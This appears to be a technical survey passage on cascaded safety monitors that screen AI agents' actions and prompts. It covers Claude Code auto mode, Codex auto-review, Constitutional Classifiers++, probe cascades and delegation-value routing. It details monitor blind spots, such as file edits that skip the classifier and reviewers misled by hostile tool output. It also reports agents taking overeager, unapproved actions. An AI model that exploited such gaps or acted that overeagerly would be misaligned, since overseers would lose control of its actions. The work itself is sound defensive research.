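Another model is usually the cheapest place to send an action that a monitor is uncertain about. In a cascade, a cheap checker checks every action and forwards some to a more expensive one. A flag-first cascade forwards every action that the cheap checker flags as risky and allows the rest. A middle-band cascade uses two thresholds to allow actions with low scores, block those with high scores and forward the ones in between.

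Suppose a flag-first cascade sends every action scoring above 0.2 to the second checker, while a middle-band cascade sends only those scoring from 0.2 to 0.8. Both send the script with hidden contents, which scores 0.5, and both allow a strange action that scores 0.03 without a second check. The middle-band cascade immediately blocks the deletion of production data, which scores 0.97, but the flag-first cascade sends it to the second checker, which can allow it.

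A flag-first cascade therefore blocks an action only if both checkers object. Adding the second checker can lower the false-positive rate but not the miss rate, which can only rise:

final false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

final miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

Here f₁ and m₁ are the first checker's error rates on all actions, and f₂ and m₂ are the second checker's error rates on the actions it receives. In a middle-band cascade, the second checker can correct both kinds of error, but only for actions inside the band.

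Under the cost rule derived earlier, it is better to flag an action before blocking it when the second check costs little. If a wrongful block costs 5, lowering the cost of a perfect second check from 1 to 0.01 raises the threshold for blocking without that check from 0.8 to 0.998, so hardly any action is worth blocking on the first score alone.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic built a flag-first cascade to protect its Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around their safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions, all meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each version checks the user's prompt together with the model's reply while the model is writing the reply.

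In one version, the first-stage model costs about a third as much per exchange as the second-stage model. Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. If a second-stage check costs 1, the average cost per exchange is 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Doubling the traffic sent to the second stage would raise the total by only 23%, so a designer with these costs has little reason to limit second checks.

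The cascade seemed about as hard to break as a single large classifier that read everything. Paid attackers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 queries to the cascade and two in 226,000 queries to the single classifier, or about 0.009 per thousand queries for each. The true rates could still differ several-fold because so few weaknesses were found. The cascade reduced compute by a factor of 5.4, but using the newer second-stage model alone would have reduced it by a factor of 3.

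The final version uses a probe as its first stage. The probe reads activations that Claude already computes, so it adds almost no computation. The second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. This system used about an eighth as much computation as the version without probes, and it flagged 0.05% of production traffic. In 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

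### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code's monitor, called auto mode, applies the flag-first design to actions. Fixed rules first allow edits to files inside the project folder and any action that only reads files. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a two-stage classifier. The first stage outputs a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the output is yes, the second stage receives the same text with a different final instruction, to reason before deciding, which makes it stronger than the first.

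Anthropic normally withholds the agent's own messages and tool outputs from the classifier. When it included them, the classifier did worse on real cases of overeager behaviour. The company suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and exposes the classifier to less of the agent's framing. A version given only tool calls, without the user's messages, missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

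| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

By the formulas above, the second stage clears about 95% of the false alarms it receives. It also wrongly clears 11% of the real overeager actions that the first stage caught, and 4% of the synthetic leaks. The 11% is only five or six actions, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

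Even so, the second stage is probably worth having. Suppose that one call in 1,000 is harmful, and that a miss counts as a loss of 100 and a wrongful block as a loss of 5. In 10,000 calls, the first stage alone would on average wrongly block 849 harmless calls and miss 0.66 harmful ones, for a total loss of about 4,310. The two stages together would wrongly block 40 and miss 1.7, for a total loss of 370. With these values, the second stage increases the loss only if more than about 4% of calls are harmful.

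Auto mode can also hand control to a person. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. If the monitor blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the same limits.

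Repetition triggers this fallback, regardless of the monitor's uncertainty. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in 16 million, and producing 20 would take about 5,000 harmless calls. So when a session reaches either limit, it is probably because the agent keeps trying something forbidden or the monitor keeps making the same mistake.

### What a third checker could recover

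The false-positive rates imply that the first stage flags 8.1% of harmless calls (810 in 10,000) that the second stage then releases. This disagreement is an uncertainty signal that requires no extra computation, since both verdicts already exist. A designer could use it to decide which calls to send to a third checker.

If 10 of 10,000 calls are harmful, the third checker would receive about 809 harmless calls and one harmful one. That is still far better than chance. The cascade allows an average of 1.7 harmful actions, and 61% of them are in the disagreement group, which makes up only 8% of the allowed calls. A random selection of the same size would contain 8% of them. (These figures combine error rates from two separate test sets, one of which has only 52 cases.)

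Reviewing the whole group by hand would cost 810 at the earlier price of 1 per review, but preventing all these misses would save only about 104. An automated checker could be much cheaper, but it would raise false alarms of its own. The next table is for a hypothetical checker that costs 0.01 per call, catches half of the harmful calls it receives and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones.

| Per 10,000 calls | 1 in 1,000 harmful | 1 in 100 harmful |
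|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls sent on | 809 | 802 |
| Harmful calls sent on | 1.0 | 10.4 |
| Loss avoided by catching half | 52 | 520 |
| Loss from new wrongful blocks | 81 | 80 |
| Price of the checks | 8 | 8 |
| Net benefit | −37 | 432 |

The price of the checks makes little difference in either case. At the lower rate of harm, the third checker's false alarms outweigh the harmful actions it catches. Even with a perfect third checker, the system would miss at least 6.6% of harmful actions, because those actions pass the first stage and never reach the third checker.

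Catching half may also be optimistic. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, for example by treating one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change did more harm than good. A stronger model that reads the same few messages could easily make the same mistake.

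Giving the monitor more facts may help more. By August 2026, Anthropic had started showing the classifier whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved changes that a command might destroy. It had also added rules about sharing data. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode on synthetic attacks before and after such changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improved monitor caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new facts rather than the new rules.

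*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on tasks that left the limits of the user's permission unclear. The miss rate was 81.0% across 128 scenarios, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* That is much worse than Anthropic's 17%, partly because the scenarios were ambiguous by design. The test also counted as misses 93 edits to project files, which skip the classifier. These edits made up 36.8% of the agents' actions that changed anything, and agents often made them when the expected command was unavailable. Escalating actions by score can't catch these edits because they never receive a score. The results don't show that people would do better, and in Anthropic's own comparison, covered in the section on human review, people did much worse.

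### Codex auto-review

OpenAI's Codex uses a fixed boundary instead of a score to decide which actions to review. The agent works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and which networks it can reach. It can act freely inside the sandbox, but any action that has to cross the boundary goes to a separate reviewer model. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

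OpenAI says the reviewer weighs an action's risk together with the user's authorisation, so a risky force-push needs clear permission, and "clean up the PR" may not be enough. Users can give that permission by selecting a denied action and approving it for a single retry. According to OpenAI, the reviewer still checks the retry, treating the approval as evidence, and can refuse again if the policy forbids that kind of override. The approval gives the reviewer information that a third model reading the same transcript could not provide.

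The Codex reviewer also sees more than auto mode does, including tool outputs and the messages the agent shows the user, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can check whether the identifier came from a query. But hostile text in a tool output can also reach the reviewer. In OpenAI's tests, attackers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands the user hadn't approved.

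On synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, the reviewer correctly denied 90.3%. This isn't directly comparable to auto mode's 83% on real cases, since synthetic cases may be easier to recognise. Like auto mode, Codex limits repeated denials. It interrupts the agent after three in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews.

### Passing on the middle of the range

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested a two-stage cascade for detecting conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The first stage was a probe on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, the model assumed to be holding the conversation. The cascade kept the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low, and sent the other conversations to a separate language model.

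The cascade works in four steps:

1. The probe scores every conversation in a batch.
2. The system finds the median score and selects a fixed share of conversations with scores closest to it in rank, for example those between the 45th and 55th percentiles.
3. The second model scores the selected conversations.
4. The final score is the average of the two scores for these conversations, and the probe's score for the rest.

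McKenzie and colleagues used the median instead of 0.5 because their probes were poorly calibrated. The probes tended to underestimate the stakes, so the score at which they were most often wrong wasn't 0.5.

The cascade saved a lot of computation. Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second stage gave about the same AUROC as running it on all of them. A fine-tuned Gemma model with one billion parameters did worse than the probe, but averaging their scores did better than either alone, presumably because they made different mistakes. When the same Gemma model was prompted instead of fine-tuned, averaging in its scores made the results much worse. No cascade beat the best single checker, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

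An appendix to the paper contains the most direct test so far of routing by risk against routing by uncertainty. McKenzie and colleagues sent the second model the conversations with the highest scores, the lowest scores or scores near the median. For each choice, they tried averaging the two models' scores, taking the higher one and keeping only the second model's. They report that median routing with averaging "consistently outperformed other strategies", but the appendix gives no figures for the comparison, so the size of the advantage is unclear. They also say they wouldn't recommend median routing in a deployed system, where the purpose of detecting high stakes would be to flag a conversation for further checks.

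*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's cascade for detecting prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. The cascade uses two fixed thresholds instead of the median. A probe allows prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Prompts in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to detect such requests.

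The band can be asymmetrical. To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a cascade that sends every validation prompt to the language model. They then return prompts to the probe in batches, working inward from the lowest and highest scores. At each step, they return whichever batch, from either end, adds the least error per language-model call saved. Some batches reduce the error, because the probe is right where the language model is wrong. Stopping after different numbers of steps gives the best available pair of thresholds for each budget.

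Error is a weighted average in which the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss rate. Because attacks are rare, this weighting can still penalize one missed attack far more than one false alarm. The probe alone had an error of 2.64%, and Flash alone had 2.04%. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. One appendix lists the share of prompts sent to Flash as about 3% for what seems to be the same cascade.

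Sending a random 8% of prompts to Flash would give an error of about 2.59%, by the approximation that Kramár and colleagues use for their error bars. A cascade can beat Flash alone only if the probe does better than Flash on at least some of the prompts it keeps. The test sets suggest how this could happen. The probe missed 3% of attacks buried in very long prompts, compared with 6% for Flash, and 2% of known jailbreaks, compared with 9%. But it missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages, compared with 14% for Flash, and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, compared with 21%. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the cascade worse.

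The evidence for the cascade's advantage is weak. The error bars overlap, and Kramár and colleagues show the cascade's error in a plot but don't give its value. They also picked the cascade's best point by comparing thresholds on the test data, which may slightly inflate the result.

Which checker is stronger also depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted. Kramár and colleagues first used an error measure that gave misses a fifth of the weight they have in the final one, and the probe scored a lower error on it than Flash (0.88% against 1.32%). A more expensive model wasn't necessarily a better second stage either, since cascades with Flash did better at every budget than cascades with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the uncertainty was again large.

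A later system changes the measure of uncertainty instead of the thresholds. *D²-Monitor* (2026) works with diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps. It counts the steps at which a lightweight probe's score is close to the decision boundary. If there are too many, a probe that uses more compute examines only the stretch of steps that contains them. Counting steps distinguishes a case that is doubtful throughout from one that is doubtful for a moment, which a single score can't do.

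### Why the median fails when harm is rare

McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half of the conversations were high-stakes. On such a set, a good probe scores most low-stakes conversations below the median and most high-stakes ones above it, so the median is close to the boundary between the two groups, where the probe makes most of its mistakes. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, the median action is an ordinary safe one.

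To calculate the effect in a simple model, suppose that the scores of harmless and harmful actions follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages two standard deviations apart. This gives an AUROC of 0.92, close to that of McKenzie and colleagues' probes. Suppose also that the second checker can examine 1,000 of 10,000 actions.

| Which 1,000 actions it examines | Probe errors among them, if half of all actions are harmful | Harmful actions among them, if 10 of 10,000 are harmful |
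|---|---|---|
| Nearest the median | 450 | 0.14 |
| Highest scores | 11 | 7.6 |
| Lowest scores | 11 | Less than 0.01 |
| Random | 159 | 1 |

(The middle column counts an error when a harmful action scores below the median or a harmless one scores above it.)

Routing by the median is clearly best in the balanced set, which fits the result in the appendix. When harm is rare, routing by the median does seven times worse than picking actions at random, while routing by risk does more than seven times better than random. The test by McKenzie and colleagues therefore provides no evidence that a monitor should escalate the middle of its ranking when harmful actions are rare.

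This problem comes from using the median, and other middle-band cascades can avoid it. The cost rule used earlier sends actions with a harm probability between 0.01 and 0.8 to review. In the simple model with 10 harmful actions in 10,000, that band contains about 160 actions, all in the top 2% of scores, and four or five of them are harmful. Almost no action has a probability above 0.8, so this band in the middle of the probability scale is at the top of the ranking and selects nearly the same actions as a flag-first cascade with a well-chosen threshold.

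The two designs would differ more if the weaker checker were much better at separating harmful actions from harmless ones, since many harmful actions would then score above 0.8. They would also differ if the uncertainty signal depended on more than the risk score. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) proposes such a design for granting agents access to tools. A language model estimates the risk of a request and its own uncertainty, and the request goes to a security officer if either exceeds its threshold. This could catch the strange action with a risk score of 0.03, which both kinds of cascade allow. However, it relies on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, and it can only add reviews.

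### From conversations to actions

Only two of the five main systems judge what an agent is about to do.

| System | What it judges | What reaches the stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | A prompt and the model's reply | Whatever the first stage flags |
| Auto mode | An agent's action | Whatever the first stage flags |
| Codex auto-review | An agent's action | Whatever has to leave the sandbox |
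| McKenzie and colleagues' cascade | A conversation | Scores nearest the median |
| Gemini cascade | A user's prompt | Scores between two thresholds |

Neither of the action monitors escalates actions with mid-range scores, and both of the cascades that escalate mid-range scores were tested on text. ReDAct improved agents' results by handing uncertain steps to a larger model, but it used the agent's uncertainty rather than a monitor's. *LEASH* (2026) applies uncertainty-aware escalation to computer-use agents.

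Results from conversations may not carry over to actions. A request for help with a cyberattack, even a disguised one, usually contains evidence of its purpose that a stronger checker could find. But whether a force-push is acceptable depends on what the user meant, which may not be clear from the transcript. McKenzie and colleagues' labels also measure stakes, not harm. A request for medical advice can be high-stakes and entirely legitimate, just as an agent can delete a database because its owner asked it to.

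Probes are also less practical for customers who use an agent through an online service, because they usually can't read the agent's activations and would have to pay for a separate model as the first stage.

Median routing also needs a batch of actions, or at least a record of recent scores, to find the median. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) avoids this by comparing each case with a threshold fixed in advance. It also points out that the stronger checker won't necessarily give a better answer when the probe is uncertain, which routing by uncertainty assumes. If the stronger checker is wrong, replacing the probe's score with the checker's can make the system less safe.

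## Predicting whether a second check will help

The main objection to routing by uncertainty is that it doesn't account for whether the second checker is more likely than the monitor to be right.

Suppose a monitor has a 60% chance of being right about the script with hidden contents, and the same chance for the force-push. A second checker that can open files might be right about the script 95% of the time. It might still be right about the force-push only 60% of the time, because it reads the same ambiguous request as the monitor. An uncertainty signal ranks the two actions equally, even though escalating the force-push to this checker would not improve accuracy.

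### When confidence alone is enough

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for a cascade of two models. If c is the cost of calling the second model, with one error counting as 1, the cascade should defer a case when

P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > c

The left side is the expected reduction in errors. It is 0.35 for the script and 0 for the force-push, so with c = 0.1 only the script should go to the second checker.

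Confidence-based routing uses only the first model's chance of being right. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that this works as well as routing by the difference between the second model's chance of being right and the first's, if both methods rank cases in the same order. The simplest example is a second model that is equally accurate on every case. If its accuracy is 95%, the difference is 0.95 minus the first model's chance, so the cases where the first model is least certain gain the most. Chow's rule covers the special case in which the second decision-maker is never wrong.

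They also tested image classifiers in three situations that break this condition. In the first, the second model was a specialist trained on every dog photo in the training set but few other photos. Confidence-based routing sent it many photos of other things, which it classified worse than the first model did. In the second, some classes had random labels, so neither model could beat chance on them and the extra calls didn't help. In the third, some classes were rare in training but not in testing, and the larger model classified them more accurately.

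In all three situations, a small network trained to predict the second model's advantage did better than confidence. Its only input was the first model's output probabilities, so it could make a prediction without running the second model. The gain was small when both models were generalists. The network could overfit when the second model was only partly specialised, because the advantage was harder to predict.

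Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, point out that escalating from a small model to a larger one helps most with questions of medium difficulty, since both models get the easy ones right and the hardest ones wrong. They tested a Gemma model with one billion parameters, backed by one with 12 billion, on 250 school mathematics problems. Disagreement among ten of the small model's answers predicted its mistakes with an AUROC of 0.87, but predicted which questions the larger model would fix with an AUROC of 0.73.

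Escalating 56% of the questions by this signal gave an accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for random escalation and 48.4% for using the larger model on everything. The reported rates imply that the larger model corrected about 45 of the roughly 140 answers it replaced and changed about six from right to wrong. The other 90 or so calls didn't affect accuracy, mostly because both models were wrong. Drawing ten samples for every question made the system use about 39% more compute than always calling the larger model, by an estimate based on model size. With five samples, it used slightly less compute and was at least as accurate.

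Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, gives a formula for the value of an escalation signal. In a cascade of two models, the gain in accuracy over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates, is

a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − 0.5) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − 0.5)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies. AUROC₁ measures how well the first model's confidence predicts whether its own answer is right, and AUROC₂ measures how well that same confidence predicts whether the second model's answer is right. With accuracies of 60% and 80%, an AUROC₁ of 0.9, and an AUROC₂ of 0.7, the gain is 6.4 percentage points. If AUROC₂ rises to 0.9, the gain falls to 3.2 points, because the second model tends to fail on the cases the first model is unsure about.

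Bouchard simulated confidence scores on competition mathematics problems, all with an AUROC₁ of 0.90. Scores that reflected only the first model's own correctness beat random escalation by 3.9 points, but scores that mostly reflected difficulty shared by all the models did 1.1 points worse than random. A signal that finds the monitor's mistakes, which is what *D²-Monitor* uses to decide when to escalate, therefore may not be useful for routing.

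Uncertainty routing can still work well when the second model is much stronger. *LEASH* hands a computer task from a weak agent to Claude Opus 5 when the weak agent's activations look more like those from its past failures than those from its successes. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the weak agent, the system completed 73.7% of tasks, compared with 61.7% when a similar share of tasks went to Opus at random. About half of this advantage came from a separate feature that checks Opus's work after the handover. Without it, the system completed 67.9% of tasks. The paper's proof assumes that the strong agent's advantage never shrinks as the estimated risk of failure rises, which may be false for tasks that are hard for both agents.

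### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training a model to decide which cases to pass on, given the strengths and weaknesses of whoever receives them. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) contrasts this with rejection learning, in which the model declines cases without regard to who will decide them. In its experiments, models that learned to defer were more accurate than rejection models at every deferral rate. The best ones also beat both the second decision-maker and an ordinary classifier working alone.

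*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes a method that trains a classifier together with a "rejector", which chooses between the classifier and the expert. The training objective treats this choice as a classification problem in which different mistakes carry different penalties. The method needs only samples of the expert's decisions, not a model of how the expert reaches them.

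These methods train the first model and the deferral rule together. A designer who already has a working monitor may prefer to train only the rule, as Jitkrittum and colleagues did with their image classifiers.

### Delegation value

In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues apply this idea to safety monitoring. Their first checker is a probe on a language model's activations, and the second is a separate language model. They define the delegation value of a case as

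P(true label) according to the second checker − P(true label) according to the first checker

Suppose the probe gives an action a 0.3 chance of being harmful and the second checker gives it 0.9. If the action is harmful, the delegation value is 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6. If it is harmless, the checkers gave the true label probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7, so the value is −0.6. Nobody can calculate the value before escalating, because it depends on the true label and on the second checker's answer. The method therefore predicts it:

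1. Run both checkers on labelled examples and calculate the delegation value of each.
2. Train another probe to predict this value from the same activations that the first probe reads.
3. Use separate labelled data to choose a threshold for the predicted value, with Learn-then-Test.
4. For each new case, call the second checker if the predicted value is above the threshold, and replace the first probe's score with the second checker's.

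The designer can set either a budget for calls to the second checker or an accuracy target. With a budget, the method limits the share of cases sent to it, for example to 35% with 90% confidence, and picks the permitted threshold that performs best on separate data. With an accuracy target, the method picks the threshold that meets the target with the fewest calls. It first discards any threshold if another performs better with fewer calls, so it may use less than the full budget.

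Delegation value differs from the value of review because it doesn't account for the losses from errors. With the losses used earlier (100 for a miss and 5 for a wrongful block), a monitor that can only allow or block should block any action with a harm probability above 4.8%. Suppose the second checker raises a harmful action's score from 0.02 to 0.10. The delegation value is 0.08, but the monitor now blocks an action it would have allowed. Raising another harmful action's score from 0.30 to 0.95 has a delegation value of 0.65 but doesn't change the decision, because the monitor would have blocked that action anyway. For an action monitor, it would make more sense to train the probe to predict how much a second check would reduce expected loss.

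### A needless call and a missed one

Pona and colleagues illustrate the difference from uncertainty routing with two cases, a radiology note about an injured wrist and a conversation in which a user asks a chatbot how to damage someone's car and gets instructions. The task is to detect high-stakes conversations, and the budget allows escalating 20% of cases, or about 25 in a batch of 128.

| | Wrist note | Car damage |
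|---|---|---|
| True label | Low stakes | High stakes |
| First probe's score | 0.05 (right) | Near 0 (wrong) |
| Second checker's score | Near 1 (wrong) | Near 1 (right) |
| Delegation value | −0.95 | +1.00 |
| Uncertainty rank in the batch | 24th | 100th |
| Routing by uncertainty | Escalates | Doesn't escalate |
| Routing by predicted value | Doesn't escalate | Escalates |

The baseline, taken from McKenzie and colleagues, measures uncertainty by how close a score is to the batch median. The wrist note's score of 0.05 was near the median, so the baseline escalated the note even though a score that low looks confident, and the second checker got it wrong. The probe for delegation value predicted −0.66 for the note, so it left the original, correct verdict in place.

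The car conversation is the more worrying case for a safety monitor. The first probe was wrong with low uncertainty, so routing by its uncertainty would not have caught the error. The other probe could catch it because it was trained on examples where the two checkers' scores differed. It may also catch an error on a strange action with a risk score of 0.03, but only if the training data contain similar cases.

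### Results with strong and weak checkers

The tests used four of the datasets from McKenzie and colleagues' work: chats about potentially harmful topics, clinical notes, doctor-patient conversations, and interactions in which a model uses tools. The probe for delegation value was trained on 1,380 examples. Another 1,586 were split evenly between setting the threshold and measuring the results.

The strong second checker was Gemma-3-27B. The weak one was Llama-3.2-1B, which is also the model whose activations the probes read, and it did worse on average than the first probe. These are the gains over uncertainty routing at a budget of 35%:

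| Second checker | Gain in AUROC (points) | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Weak | 4.4 | 6.6 |

With the strong checker, almost all the gain came from the new signal. Ranking each batch by predicted value, without a calibrated threshold, raised AUROC by 3.8 points and accuracy by 2.8 points. The main comparison is slightly uneven because the baseline averages the two checkers' scores, while the new method replaces one with the other. But when Pona and colleagues used the same rule for both, the new method kept its advantage at low and moderate budgets.

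Being able to leave budget unspent was important with the weak checker. With a budget of 80%, the baseline sent 80% of cases to the checker, which was usually worse than the probe. The new method sent about 35% and did better on both measures. The new method is therefore safer when the designer isn't sure how good the second checker is.

Pona and colleagues tested the accuracy guarantee separately on 500 random splits of the data, using the strong checker and a target of 80% accuracy with 90% confidence. They compared Learn-then-Test with a simpler procedure that accepts any threshold with at least 80% measured accuracy on the same data.

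| | With formal testing | Without formal testing |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that missed the accuracy target | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Trials that produced a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Average share of cases escalated | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

(The last two rows cover only the trials that produced a threshold.)

The guarantee held, but it more than doubled the number of calls. In a third of the trials, the method returned no threshold, and the designer would have needed more data, a better checker or a lower target. Of the trials that returned a threshold, 8.5% missed the target.

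### How good the predictions are

The rank correlation between predicted and true delegation values was a modest 0.33 for the strong checker and 0.57 for the weak one, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. A designer who chose the strong checker for its accuracy would have less reliable predictions of delegation value.

The results also varied between datasets. This table shows the average delegation value of the cases that each method sent to the strong checker. The share of cases sent is in brackets. The overall budget was 20%.

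| Dataset | All cases | Chosen by predicted value | Chosen by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially harmful chats | 0.24 | 0.47 (32%) | 0.49 (11%) |
| Clinical notes | 0.10 | 0.38 (8%) | 0.12 (15%) |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 0.14 | 0.25 (32%) | 0.33 (11%) |
| Tool use | 0.09 | 0.30 (8%) | 0.16 (35%) |

In two of the four datasets, the cases selected by uncertainty had a higher average value than those selected by predicted value. But selecting by uncertainty yielded only about a third as many cases there, which makes a high average easier to achieve. Multiplying each average by the share of cases selected gives the benefit per case across the whole dataset. By that measure, predicted value did better on both of these datasets (about 0.15 against 0.06 on the chats) and on the clinical notes.

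On the tool-use data, which are the closest to an action monitor's work, uncertainty routing got about 2.5 times the total benefit of routing by predicted value. It made almost five times as many calls, though each call chosen by predicted value brought nearly twice the benefit. Over all four datasets, however, routing by predicted value had the higher benefit per case (roughly 0.07 versus 0.04) and made fewer calls.

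A bigger problem is that half the cases in each dataset are high-stakes, so a prediction learned from them can have the wrong sign when harm is rare. For example, in a group of similar-looking actions, the second checker might have a delegation value of +0.8 on the harmful ones and −0.2 on the harmless ones. If half are harmful, the average is +0.3. If one in 100 is harmful, the average is −0.19, and replacing the score does more damage than good by this measure.

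The balanced data also favour the baseline's median routing, and none of the strategies compared escalates the cases with the highest risk scores. The experiments therefore show that routing by predicted value can beat routing by one kind of uncertainty, but they do not test whether it can beat routing by risk score.

The probe also needs maintenance because its training targets come from a particular pair of checkers. Replacing the second checker means running the new one on the labelled examples, retraining the probe and recalibrating the threshold. A company that updates its monitor every few months would have to repeat this each time.

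### Tests on question answering

Bouchard independently tested whether predicting the benefit of escalation works better than using confidence. He built cascades from eight language models on five benchmarks and compared nine escalation signals. Five came directly from token probabilities. Two were small models trained to predict whether the current answer was right, and two were trained to predict whether the next model would do better. The table shows, for the best signal of each type, how many percentage points more accurate a two-model cascade was than the best single model at the same budget.

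| Benchmark | Token probabilities | Trained on correctness | Trained on benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 6.5 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 8.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.3 |

Training on benefit did at least as well as training on correctness on every benchmark. But it beat the best untrained signal by at most 0.7 points and did worse than that signal on SimpleQA. Most of the value came from having a second model and a reasonable signal, so the extra training might not be worthwhile.

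Adding more models helped even less. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. In simulations, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks when the confidence scores were much better than real ones and reflected only the current model's correctness. These results are averages over many budgets and tasks with right or wrong answers, so a third checker might still help if it has different information, such as the user's reply to a question.

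### When the second check settles the truth

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study a system that can accept an answer, reject it or send it to a strong verifier. If the first check's score is calibrated, the best policy has two thresholds with a review band between them, as in the three-way rule derived earlier. Confidence is enough to decide which answers to send for review in this setting, because they treat the strong verifier's verdict as the truth, which makes the second check equally good on every case.

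The number of strong checks depends on how "sharp" the weaker check's scores are, meaning how often they are close to 0 or 1. On small Sudoku puzzles, where the scores were sharp, the system solved 43.1% of puzzles using 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, compared with 44.2% using 5.32 when it verified every step. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the scores were less sharp, it reached 60% accuracy using 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% using 2.8.

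The algorithm adjusts both thresholds during use. To get the missing labels, it sends a small random share of the confident cases to the strong verifier, like the random checks of allowed actions described earlier. For an action monitor, the guarantee would be weak when harm is rare. By the paper's formula, with 5% of confident cases checked and 95% confidence, one of the error terms is still 42 percentage points after 1,000 harmful actions. The measured error rates were much better than the guarantee and settled near their 15% targets.

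### Support for agents

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026), by the same group, treats uncertainty as a joint property of an agent and its support, which can be a person, a tool or extra information. The value of support is the probability that it would materially improve the agent's output, and the best policy is to ask for support whenever this value is above a threshold. The designer sets a limit on the rate of missed support. If support would have helped in 200 cases and the agent acted alone in 20 of them, that rate is 10%.

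The tests covered medical diagnosis, database questions, household robot plans and mathematics, with three language models as agents. In the baseline, each agent decided for itself when to ask for support. Agents aren't good at this, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju likewise found models overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition. With a score learned from the text of the task and updated after each use of support, agents needed less support than in the baseline for the same rate of missed support in all 12 combinations of task and agent. The agent's stated confidence was unreliable as a score, because agents using it needed less support than in the baseline in some combinations and much more in others.

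This definition of value ignores the damage that support can do. If support turns a right answer into a wrong one, the case counts the same as one in which support changes nothing, whereas its delegation value would be negative. The researchers also suggest that, when support is reliable, any change in the output can be a sign that it helped. For an action monitor, this would count every reversal by the second checker as an improvement, including reversals that let harmful actions through.

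The study covers only whether to ask for support and leaves the choice among kinds of support to future work. The hidden script and the force-push need different checks. A monitor that predicted how much each available check would help could send the script to a checker that can read files and the force-push to the user. Training it would require labelled examples of how much each check improves the decision, which are slow and expensive to collect when a person does the check.

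## Sending uncertain actions to people

Some doubts, such as whether "clean up the PR" covered a force-push, need a person to resolve them. The three-way rule derived earlier assumes that a review always finds the truth, but reviewers miss things, and they seem to miss more as requests pile up.

### What people catch

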